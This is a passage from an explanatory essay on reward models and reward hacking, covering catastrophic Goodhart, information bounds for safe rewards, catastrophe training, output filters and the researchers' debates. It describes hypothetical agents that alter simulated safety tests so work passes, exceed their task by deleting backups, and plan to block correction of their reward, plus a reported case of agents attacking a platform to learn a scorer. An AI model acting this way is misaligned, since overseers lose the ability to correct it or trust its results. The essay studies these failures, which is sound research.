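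Uncertainty about the reward for lava doesn't by itself stop the robot from driving across it. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10 and +10 for a square of lava equally likely, and that going round reduces the reward by 1. The expected reward for the square is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and plan for the worst of them. It then counts the square as −10 and goes round. This calculation needs a reference point, because rewards have no absolute level, and the best results came from comparing each path with typical terrain on the training map.

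In the experiments, lava covered 5% of each test map, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered it. In one version, which closely resembles a reward model, they fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of raw sensor readings from dirt, grass and targets, but none from lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava, about as well as in an easier version where it had a lava detector. In another version, a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types, and the reward used only that label. Every method did much worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

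A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They also used only simple linear rewards on small maps, and the method can't be expected to work unless something close to the intended reward is among the candidates. In 1930, someone who described refrigerants only by whether they poison people or burn would have had the same difficulty, because neither feature could have raised a doubt about ozone.

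### Misprediction and misjudgement

If Midgley's team had known in 1928 that their gas would thin the ozone layer and cause skin cancer, they would have had good reason to look for another. They predicted the effects wrongly, but there was little wrong with how they judged outcomes. After 1974, manufacturers disputed whether CFCs were destroying ozone, not whether losing it would be bad. By contrast, a reward model that overrates an outcome may give it a high score even when that outcome is described completely and correctly.

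The two faults need different remedies. Better forecasting would have prevented the damage from CFCs, but it makes a policy that maximises a faulty reward model more dangerous, because the policy can reach the overrated outcome more reliably. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, it was the larger networks that learned to stop a car on the ramp.

Not all human side effects fit this description. Midgley also developed leaded petrol, although people already knew lead was poisonous. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, yet companies sold leaded petrol for decades. The harm seems to have come more from pursuing an objective, profit, that left out other people's health than from a failure to predict it.

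Reward models can also inherit raters' mispredictions. Raters in 1930 would have preferred a CFC to ammonia as a refrigerant, and a reward model trained on their choices would have learned the same preference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a criterion that leaves out important consequences from a system's failure to learn the intended behaviour, and a learned reward can have both problems. Better-informed raters would correct the preference for CFCs, but they would not correct high scores that the model wrongly gives to outcomes no rater has seen.

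The comparison also fails because an optimiser selects for overestimates, so it in effect searches for outcomes that people would approve of by mistake, which people don't normally do. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand has a hidden fault. If the fault doesn't affect the test results, the winning candidate has a 0.1% chance of having it, however many candidates there are. If the fault also raises a candidate's score above every candidate without it, the chance is about 10% with 100 candidates and 99% with 5,000. CFCs are an intermediate case, since their inertness both improved the test results and caused the harm, but no one was rewarding the destruction of ozone.

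### Whether human judgement is any safer

All this assumes that people judge an outcome correctly once they understand it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, questioned that assumption in December 2018 in two posts on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. AI could give people so much power, or put them in such new situations, that their values no longer apply or give more or less random answers.

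Dai's argument also weakens the contrast over search. An AI system that sincerely tries to find out what people most want may, in effect, search for inputs on which their judgement fails. It might come up with a new addiction or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a blunter version of the argument, which compares a person to a badly designed AI, "only 'safe' in the sense of having passed certain tests" on a narrow range of inputs. Midgley's gas had also passed tests that covered only a narrow range of conditions.

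One objection is that people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation well enough to judge it. Such reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones in which humans evolved. Dai answers that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already want to believe, and that this safeguard may fail against a strong optimiser. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives this some small-scale support, because training a model for human approval made people accept more wrong answers. But those people misjudged facts, and the experiment did not test whether their values could fail in the same way.

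If Dai is right, the true reward itself becomes uncertain, because people may have no agreed account of what it means to judge a sufficiently strange outcome correctly. The difficulty is much smaller for harms that people already know. In 1930, for example, people needed no new moral insight to recognise skin cancer as a harm. People who see such a harm in time can still correct a reward model that scores it highly.

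## When an error becomes catastrophic

Most of the reward model errors described so far were harmful but fixable. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update within days. An error is catastrophic if it leads the policy to an outcome that is worse than not using the system and is hard or impossible to reverse. Researchers have tried to explain catastrophic errors by the size of rare errors, the power of the optimiser, and plans that an agent can complete before anyone corrects the reward model. Each explanation relies on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

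### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects against a reward model whose errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. They treat each score as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly large values become rare. A quantity *X* is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

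which means that its extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. A score with a standard normal distribution exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ answers. If the chance of exceeding *t* is instead 1/*t*² for every *t* above 1, the score exceeds 10 once in a hundred answers and 100,000 once in ten billion.

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can raise its average score by 10 at almost no cost in KL divergence. Suppose it gives answers that score above 100,000 once in 20,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Such answers score 200,000 on average, so they add 10 to the overall average. If *p* is their new probability and *q* the old one, the divergence is approximately

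$$p\left(\log\frac{p}{q}-1\right)=0.00005\times(\log 500{,}000-1)\approx 0.0006\text{ nats}.$$

With the normal distribution, the smallest KL divergence that raises the average score by 10 is 10²/2 = 50 nats, which comes from shifting the whole distribution. With the heavy-tailed distribution, the same gain requires only about 0.000008 nats if the policy gives answers scoring above 10 million once in 2 million attempts.

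Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed score. A policy can raise the average score by any amount while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The penalised objective also has no exact solution, because the factor *e*^(*r*/τ) grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so for every policy there is another that scores higher on that objective.

If the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before in 19,999 of every 20,000 answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the term means only that optimisation achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls useless optimisation a weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful optimisation a strong one. The result would be a catastrophe in the usual sense only if the overrated answer were also extremely harmful.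 A chatbot with a million conversations a day would give that answer about 50 times a day, and the KL penalty would be the same whether it was harmless gibberish or a working recipe for a weapon.

Training may never find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, and the true reward could still improve. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once the average score is very large, making ordinary answers worse barely lowers it, so the policy can trade quality for more extreme errors. Capping the reward would prevent this but could cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

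### Modest errors in the wrong places

Kwa and colleagues reach a much more favourable result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. The exponential factor in the exact solution then splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so errors do not stop optimisation from favouring better answers. If both are normal with a variance of 1 and τ is 0.5, the average true reward rises by 2, as much as it would with a perfect reward model. The errors only increase the KL divergence needed for this gain, from 2 nats to 4. A weaker penalty raises the true reward further.

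*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for best-of-*n* sampling when true rewards have an upper limit. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the true reward of the selected answer approaches that limit as *n* grows. If the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, the true reward levels off below the limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it eventually falls back to the average for a randomly chosen answer.

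The weak assumption is that a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward fell, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-*n* perform worse than random selection if the errors vary most among the worst answers.

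Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. A moderately high score is then a good sign, but a very high one is a bad sign:

| Answers scoring above | Share that are good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.02% |

This pattern is plausible for a reward model trained on many good answers but on examples of only a few of the many ways an answer can be bad.

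Errors with a lighter tail can even do more harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true reward is smallest. The true reward averages 1 overall. Among outcomes with an error above 10, it averages 0.01 if the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*², and 0.0001 if that chance is 1/*t*⁴. Large errors are rarer in the second case, but they are a stronger sign of a bad outcome. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from large errors, so the true reward eventually falls faster in the second case as the score rises. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing which outcomes extreme errors affect as well as how often they occur.

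### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples seldom include extreme cases, so the researchers also ran an automated search for texts that the larger model would overrate. The chatbot would almost never write such a text itself, so a policy that used the search's best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet its average score would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could always give answers from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the chatbot's ordinary answers, which would raise the average score far more.

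These results show no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed scores also do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, since heavy-tailed errors and true rewards could offset each other, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Gui and colleagues looked at 65 combinations of task and reward model, using tasks whose answers software could check. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. However, the data contained only 32 answers per prompt. Under the paper's bound, a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores can change the average result of best-of-32 by at most 0.3% of the reward range. A developer could therefore see no decline when selecting from 32 answers but see one when selecting from 10,000.

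In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that public reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to exploit a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the answers without seeing the prompts. Despite a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As training continued, scores from a second reward model rose and then fell.

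This set-up was deliberately adversarial, and a tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy in the mathematical sense. Still, the result suggests that tests on ordinary answers can underestimate the errors a strong optimiser will find.

### The power of the optimiser

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that if an agent is capable enough, almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes will lead to disaster. They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance:

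- **An uninformed policy** contains no information about the world or about what people want. If a neural network with random parameters controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over and stay there. The best expected true reward of any such policy is the contemporary value *V*₀, which represents the world before anyone uses the AI.
- **An uninformed reward** contains no such information either, but an agent that understands the world maximises it. The agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected true reward from this procedure is the primordial value *V̄*.

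Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between *V*₀ and *V̄* + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case. A catastrophic result is therefore worse than that of an ignorant and incompetent policy. The definition does not also require the harm to be irreversible.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, nobody is likely to accept its changes, so it does little damage. Suppose instead that it is highly capable and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The developer could change the reward to rule out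 this plan, but there are too many others to list.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe reward function *r̂* must contain about the true reward *r**:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\max_o\, p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here Bern(*p*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The attainability *p*_att(*o*) is the chance that a capable agent aiming for outcome *o* would achieve it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

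An outcome in this theory is a complete future history. For the coding agent, that includes every future request, measurement and log entry, so the agent probably can't bring about any particular history. A reward function that identifies one good history is therefore not enough. In a simplified version of the proof, the outcomes fall into *L* groups, and only one group will be attainable. Nobody knows in advance which one, so the reward function has to rank a good outcome highest in every group. If rewards in different groups are unrelated, each group needs its own information, so the total information needed grows in proportion to *L*.

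With a safety threshold of 0.5, the bound gives these figures:

| *V̄* + σ̄/2 | Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 23 bits |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 10 | 90 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a billion | 9.0 billion bits |

Dividing the first quantity by 10,000 raises the requirement only about fourfold, but dividing the probability that a given outcome is attainable by 100 million raises the requirement by a factor of 100 million. The bound is therefore demanding almost entirely because any given outcome is so unlikely to be attainable.

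Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But fully describing a history takes far more information than picking out a good one. With a threshold of 0.5, the second factor in the formula would reach one terabyte only if *V̄* + σ̄/2 were about 2 to the power of −16 trillion.

Each comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so if comparisons were the only source of information, 2.3 billion bits would require at least 2.3 billion of them. Gao and colleagues used 100,000. However, 2.3 billion bits is less than 300 megabytes. Developers usually build reward models from language models that have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about which outcomes people consider good or bad. The bound applies to information from every source,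 so it is less prohibitive than a requirement for 2.3 billion comparisons would be.

### Whether generalisation weakens the bound

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. This is false for two histories of a power grid that differ by a single log entry. Reward models are useful only because they can generalize from some examples to others.

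Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, which sorts outcomes into classes. All outcomes in a class have the same true reward, and the rewards of different classes are independent. The formula is the same except that it uses the attainability of a class instead of that of a single outcome. They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much. If each action has a definite result, and the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable, a class is no easier to attain than any one of its members.

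The result depends on that last condition. Suppose a class contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, at least one outcome is attainable about 0.1% of the time, and the requirement falls from 2.3 billion bits to about 2,300. With a billion outcomes, it falls to fewer than 4 bits. Real outcomes lie somewhere between these extremes. But if a class consists of all the ways a grid could get through a year without a blackout, the agent has a good chance of attaining one of them even if most of the individual outcomes are impossible.

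Because the formula uses the most attainable class, the theorem is much weaker when the agent has even one reliable and acceptable option. An agent that can always stop work and leave the grid to its human operators may have such an option. A reward for stopping would then be safe and take very little information to specify, though the agent would be useless. The theorem gives a good reason to distrust a simple reward for an extremely capable agent, but it does not show that a reward that generalises broadly and accurately would need an impossible amount of data.

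The result from Marklund and colleagues goes further than the error-regret mismatch of Fluri and colleagues in one respect. Fluri and colleagues prove that some reward model with a low average error can lead to a bad policy. Under the assumptions of Marklund and colleagues, every reward function with too little information leads to catastrophic performance on average, so developers could not rely on luck.

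### Why limited optimisation can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They use a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are actually better than others, some combination of reward function and optimisation level improves on *V*₀, even with very little information about the true reward.

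A small example shows the effect. A policy gives good answers (true reward 1) and useless ones (0) about equally often, and once in a million attempts gives a disastrous one (−100). The reward model scores the good and useless answers correctly but gives the disastrous one a 10. If λ is the strength of optimisation, equal to 1/τ in the usual objective, the average true reward changes as follows:

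| Strength λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −99 |

The best strength here is about 0.6, and the gain is already gone at about 0.8. The theorem proves that a useful level exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it. Limiting the agent also reduces the good it can do.

It is unclear how well the theory describes systems in use today. Developers usually stop training early and freeze the system's parameters, so the deployed system does not explicitly maximise a reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. They also assume that the reward is fixed before the agent learns about its environment, and suggest continuing to learn people's preferences as a possible remedy. People could then correct a wrong score after seeing its effects, if they see them in time.

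### Plans that leave no time for correction

Continuing feedback corrected many errors in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, but this safeguard relies on the agent trying a behaviour before it learns to prefer it. An agent that plans may be able to avoid that step. The argument for why this could be catastrophic has five premises:

1. People judge every outcome correctly, but their judgements are expensive, so a reward model scores most of the agent's behaviour.
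2. The agent and the reward model train at the same time, and people keep labelling new behaviour.
3. The reward model still overrates some outcomes that are unlike any people have labelled.
4. The agent tries to maximise the reward model's score and has no other goal. It can work out which actions would lead to a high score without having tried them.
5. At least one overrated outcome within the agent's reach causes irreversible harm as soon as it happens.

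If all five premises hold, the agent can cause the harm before anyone has a chance to label it. The premises already assume perfect feedback and an agent with no hidden goals, so neither better raters nor a more obedient agent would solve the problem.

Suppose people label 1% of an agent's behaviour at random. An agent that learns by trial and error might repeat a new trick 300 times before it becomes a habit, which gives people a 95% chance of labelling at least one attempt. A planning agent may need to act only once. People then have a 1% chance of labelling the act, and any label would arrive after the harm. The planning agent might also predict that people will lower its plan's score once they see the result. The current reward model would score that correction as a loss, so the highest-scoring plan may include preventing it.

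The third premise has some support from image classifiers. When researchers adjust an image to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog, the result often doesn't look like a dog. Larger reward models may generalise much better, and perhaps well enough. But they would have to be right about everything a planner could reach, which is a much higher standard than resisting small changes to familiar inputs. A model that met this standard might need to reason about goals, which could introduce new risks.

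The fifth premise is also uncertain. The highest-scoring outcomes might be slightly odd but still close to what people want, and the loss would then be small. An agent with little access to the outside world may be unable to do anything irreversible. A developer could have the reward model score plans as well as results, and penalise any plan that looks for flaws in the reward model. That would help only if the reward model recognised such plans, and a capable agent would have a reason to find plans it missed.

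Another reply is that the argument describes an inner alignment failure in the reward model, in which a system trained on the right objective learns a different one. The reward model received correct labels but learned a rule that matched them only on familiar examples. This description is fair, and it shows that the reward model's generalisation needs fixing rather than the human feedback. But the agent could still act on the wrong score before anyone noticed it.

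Some evidence suggests that current agents try to find out how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. This bears only indirectly on learned rewards, because the agents' task was to capture a hidden piece of data, OpenAI apparently never ran the AI judge the agents were trying to fool, and METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

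## What robustness a learned reward needs

A learned reward doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, because a reward model can misjudge many outcomes without doing any harm. Its errors matter when they lead the policy to prefer a bad outcome to a good one, so good average accuracy isn't enough. The robustness requirement has to be stricter when the worst outcomes are very bad or when people can't correct an error before it does damage. Researchers disagree about whether reward models can meet such a requirement, and some doubt that they have to.

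### From correct rankings to small errors everywhere

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on its servers. People have compared three options: doing nothing, compressing old logs and removing duplicate files. The agent could also move old files to a new storage system, which would be best, or delete the backups, which would be ruinous. Three possible reward models score the options as follows:

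| Option | True reward | Model that fits the comparisons | Cautious model | Model accurate everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Remove duplicate files | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Use the new storage system | 1 | 0.9 | −5 | 0.95 |
| Delete the backups | −100 | 1.5 | −5 | −100 |

The weakest requirement is a correct ranking on the training distribution. All three models meet it, but a policy that maximises the first model's scores still deletes the backups.

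Ranking every possible outcome correctly would prevent that choice, but it wouldn't be enough when a plan's result is uncertain. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a success 1 and a disaster −100, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and −1. The ranking is correct, but a plan with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster scores 0.4 on average, which beats doing nothing, while its true average is −29.3. So the sizes of rewards matter too, and Ibarz and colleagues found that these are hard to learn from comparisons.

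A stricter requirement is accuracy on whatever the trained policy will produce. If π̂ is the trained policy, *R* the true reward and *R̂* the reward model, the average error over the policy's own outcomes must be small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\hat\pi}\,\big|\hat R(o)-R(o)\big|\le\epsilon.$$

The first model fails this test because its policy deletes the backups, and the model scores this 101.5 too high. A developer whose reward model passes knows how good the policy is. But nobody can run the test in advance, because the policy's behaviour depends on the reward model.

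Passing also doesn't make the policy good. If a reward model scored doing nothing at 0 and everything else at −200, its policy would do nothing, and the model would score that exactly right. A small average error can also hide a rare disaster. If the agent deleted the backups once in 100,000 runs, the first model's mistake would add only about 0.001 to the average error.

The strictest of these requirements is that *R̂*(*o*) be within a small δ of *R*(*o*) for every outcome *o*. The third model meets it with δ = 0.05. Such a model could still rank an outcome worth 0.80 above one worth 0.85, but the requirement limits how much reward can be lost by following a wrong ranking.

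### The most that a small error can cost

Let *J*(π) be the average true reward of a policy and *Ĵ*(π) its average score. If no outcome's score is off by more than δ, no policy's average score is either. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward, and π̂ the one with the highest score. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\hat\pi) &\ge \hat J(\hat\pi)-\delta && \text{(the score is at most } \delta \text{ too high)}\\
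&\ge \hat J(\pi^*)-\delta && \text{(no policy scores higher than } \hat\pi)\\
&\ge J(\pi^*)-2\delta && \text{(the score is at most } \delta \text{ too low).}
\end{aligned}$$

The loss is therefore at most 2δ, however hard the developer optimises, and it can reach that limit. With δ = 0.05, outcomes worth 1 and 0.9 could both score 0.95, and the policy might pick the worse one, for a loss of 0.1. For the same reason, the reward model in an earlier example, which was off by 0.04 on every answer, could cause a loss of at most 0.08.

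Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores, so a developer may add any constant to all the scores for a prompt before measuring δ. In long tasks, if the reward model scores each step separately, the errors add up. An error of 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps can shift the total score by 1 and reduce the true reward achieved by up to 2.

The difficulty is that "everywhere" includes outcomes that nobody has seen or imagined. Fluri and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness, because it holds only when the average error is so low that even the rarest outcome cannot have a large error.

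### Why overestimates are worse than underestimates

The derivation assumes more than it needs. It only requires that the score of π̂ not be much too high and the score of π* not be much too low. It doesn't matter if π̂ is scored too low, π* is scored too high, or other policies are scored incorrectly.

The good policy also doesn't have to be the best one. Let π_g be any policy that the developer would be content with, such as the way a competent person does the job. If the reward model overestimates the trained policy by at most *a* and underestimates π_g by at most *b*, then

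$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-a\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi_g)-a\;\ge\;J(\pi_g)-a-b.$$

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.05, the trained policy is at most 0.15 worse than the competent person, and it may be much better. The optimiser only has to find a policy that scores at least as high as π_g, not the highest-scoring one. A developer can check this because both scores are observable.

Nobody knows before training which policy will result, so in practice the reward model must not greatly overestimate anything the policy can reach, and there must be at least one good policy that it does not greatly underestimate. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the only requirement is that no outcome much worse than that good policy scores above it. In the table, the cautious model scores deleting the backups 95 points too high, but this does no harm because removing duplicates still scores higher.

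The two kinds of error can lead to very different losses. The cautious model undervalues the new storage system, so its policy removes duplicates instead, for a loss of 0.2. The loss from underestimating a strange outcome can never exceed the gap between that outcome and the best option still available. The first model overvalues deleting the backups, for a loss of 101, and the loss from an overestimate is limited only by how bad the worst outcome is.

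Not every overestimate of reward is dangerous. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and McLean, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that gets a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. Because of an error, it also gets +3 for repeatedly circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone could use the stickers to delay the passengers, but the error gives the car no incentive to crash.

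This suggests giving low scores to anything unfamiliar. In theory, a developer could start with recordings of people doing the task and the true reward for each, and fit a reward model that doesn't underestimate those rewards. The developer would then train a policy, lower the scores of whatever the policy does without underestimating the recordings, and repeat. If this process converged, the policy would do the task about as well as the people or better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot followed a similar principle when it avoided lava because it had no evidence about it.

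One objection is that a system that avoids everything new is of little use. Leike and colleagues wanted learned rewards so that a system could outperform its trainers, which it can't do if every unfamiliar method scores badly. Gleave and McLean describe the same limit in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrations. This gives the system little incentive to exploit errors, but limits its performance to about the demonstrators' level.

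Caution about unfamiliar answers is also hard to define. Almost every long answer is new in its exact wording, so the reward model has to distinguish the differences that matter, and its ability to generalise in this way was already in doubt. The familiar option isn't always safe either. A car that stops in the fast lane to avoid hitting an object it doesn't recognise may cause an accident.

### Handling catastrophes separately

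A developer can reserve caution for outcomes that nobody could accept. *Learning with catastrophes* (Paul Christiano, 2019; first posted in 2016) defines a catastrophe as an outcome that people would refuse to accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

In Christiano's model, an agent works through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. A separate judge decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. During training, the judge can examine any transcript, including invented ones, so the agent can learn about catastrophes before it acts in the real world. The agent can't consult the judge while acting because there is no time for a review. Its performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total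 reward if none occurs.

The separation makes the ordinary reward model's task much easier. Its mistakes can reduce reward by at most 1 per episode, so it only needs to be accurate on average. The judge, or a model trained to imitate it, only has to give a yes or no, and false alarms are acceptable as long as some good options remain open.

Adversarial training would be simple with unlimited computing power. Before each episode, the developer would search all possible environments for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, add the transcript of that catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search found none. Christiano argues that this process must end if the agent's learning algorithm is competent, because the number of added transcripts is limited by the time needed to learn the best policy that avoids catastrophes, plus the number of episodes.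 But the search takes exponentially long. In practice, an adversary that learns to construct dangerous situations would have to replace it, and Christiano doubts that this would work without other techniques.

The proposal also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that this is false if the judge looks only at outcomes, since some environments lead to disaster whatever the agent does. Christiano's definition partly addresses this by counting a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could be expected to handle. Shah observes that the aim is then to avoid only foreseeable catastrophes. Putting CFCs into refrigerators in 1930 would probably not have counted as one.

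Shah also wondered whether the extra training was necessary, since even a fairly simple agent that accepts correction should know enough to avoid disasters. Wei Dai replied, and Shah agreed, that without the training developers might get an agent that only appears to accept correction on the training distribution.

The judge can also fail, because a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. *Online Learning 2*, a follow-up, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but says they seem "very tricky to meet". For example, the agent must start with an at least partly correct hypothesis about where catastrophes lie, and its mistakes during training must have no effect outside the simulation.

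A simpler version of the idea filters the policy's outputs without changing the policy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes a classifier that checks a text generator's outputs. The system keeps sampling until the classifier accepts an output.

Suppose 1% of the generator's outputs are unsafe, and the classifier misses one in a thousand of these while wrongly rejecting half of the safe ones. About one accepted answer in 50,000 is then unsafe, and the false alarms only raise the average number of draws per answer from about one to about two.

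The calculation assumes that the generator wasn't trained against the classifier, which was true in the project Ziegler describes. If training had turned all the unsafe outputs into kinds that the classifier misses, about 2% of accepted answers would be unsafe, twice the rate with no filter. Separating catastrophes from ordinary quality makes the requirement simpler, but training a policy to pass the filter still favors outputs that the classifier wrongly accepts.

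### Asking a person when unsure

When there is time, a system can refer doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if it works and −100 if it fails, and that asking reduces the value by 0.05 but prevents the failure. If *p* is the chance of failure, acting without asking is worth 1 − 101*p* on average and asking is worth 0.95 − *p*, so asking is better whenever *p* is above 1 in 2,000. Referring doubtful cases keeps more of the value of new ideas than avoiding all new ideas would, because a person can approve a new storage system and block the deletion of backups.

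Asking a person works only if the system can detect when its reward estimate is uncertain. If the reward model confidently overrates deleting the backups, the system will never ask. Disagreement among several reward models can reveal some of this uncertainty, but in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, all five models in an ensemble erred in the same direction. The person must also judge the plan correctly and must not receive too many questions. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and refers 1% of them, people have to answer 10,000 questions daily.

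### Whether a reward model must withstand attack

Gleave and McLean argue that vulnerable reward models are a central risk for AI alignment. They describe the reward model as a helper that steers a main system. Training the main system to raise its score also pushes it to exploit the helper. They rate the risk of exploitation high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low to medium for imitation learning, though they call these ratings subjective.

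Much of Gleave and McLean's evidence comes from the board game Go. Gleave and other researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The attacker won 97% of its games, although its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they train to withstand an opponent. In 2023, Gleave and McLean knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had survived a well-resourced attack.

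They would consider the problem solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which doesn't require the error to be small everywhere. They worry because they assume that reward models will remain easy to fool as policies become more capable, and that ordinary training will find errors much as a deliberate attacker does. The Go result supports the assumption that a highly skilled system can still have serious flaws. It is weaker evidence about a reward model that keeps learning, because the attacker trained against a fixed opponent.

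Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made that objection in comments on the essay. He argued that if people keep labelling the policy's latest behaviour, the reward model only has to capture their preferences about that behaviour well enough to allow a little more optimisation before the next update. The final product is the policy, so errors left in the reward model at the end do no harm if the feedback has produced a good policy. On this view, a lack of robustness just means that developers need more comparisons, and Greenblatt expects larger models to need fewer. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* makes a related argument, that much of the earlier alignment work is necessary only if RLHF is "prohibitively sample-inefficient".

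Greenblatt accepts that the reply depends on people recognising the bad behaviour and on the damage being small enough to correct afterwards. Greenblatt treats human robustness as a separate problem and sets aside high-stakes failures, where a single act could be disastrous. For those failures, Greenblatt suggests that a reward model could filter outputs while the system runs, provided it never overestimates a very bad output by giving it a decent score. Its other scores would not need to be accurate.

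Gleave largely agreed that, with repeated human feedback, the problem was how many comparisons a developer needs. At worst, the policy might move endlessly from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But Gleave thought the number of comparisons could be enormous. Suppose the reward model's errors depend on 20 yes-or-no features of an answer. Twenty corrections are enough if the model learns how one feature matters from each, but it may need more than a million if each correction fixes only one exact combination of features.

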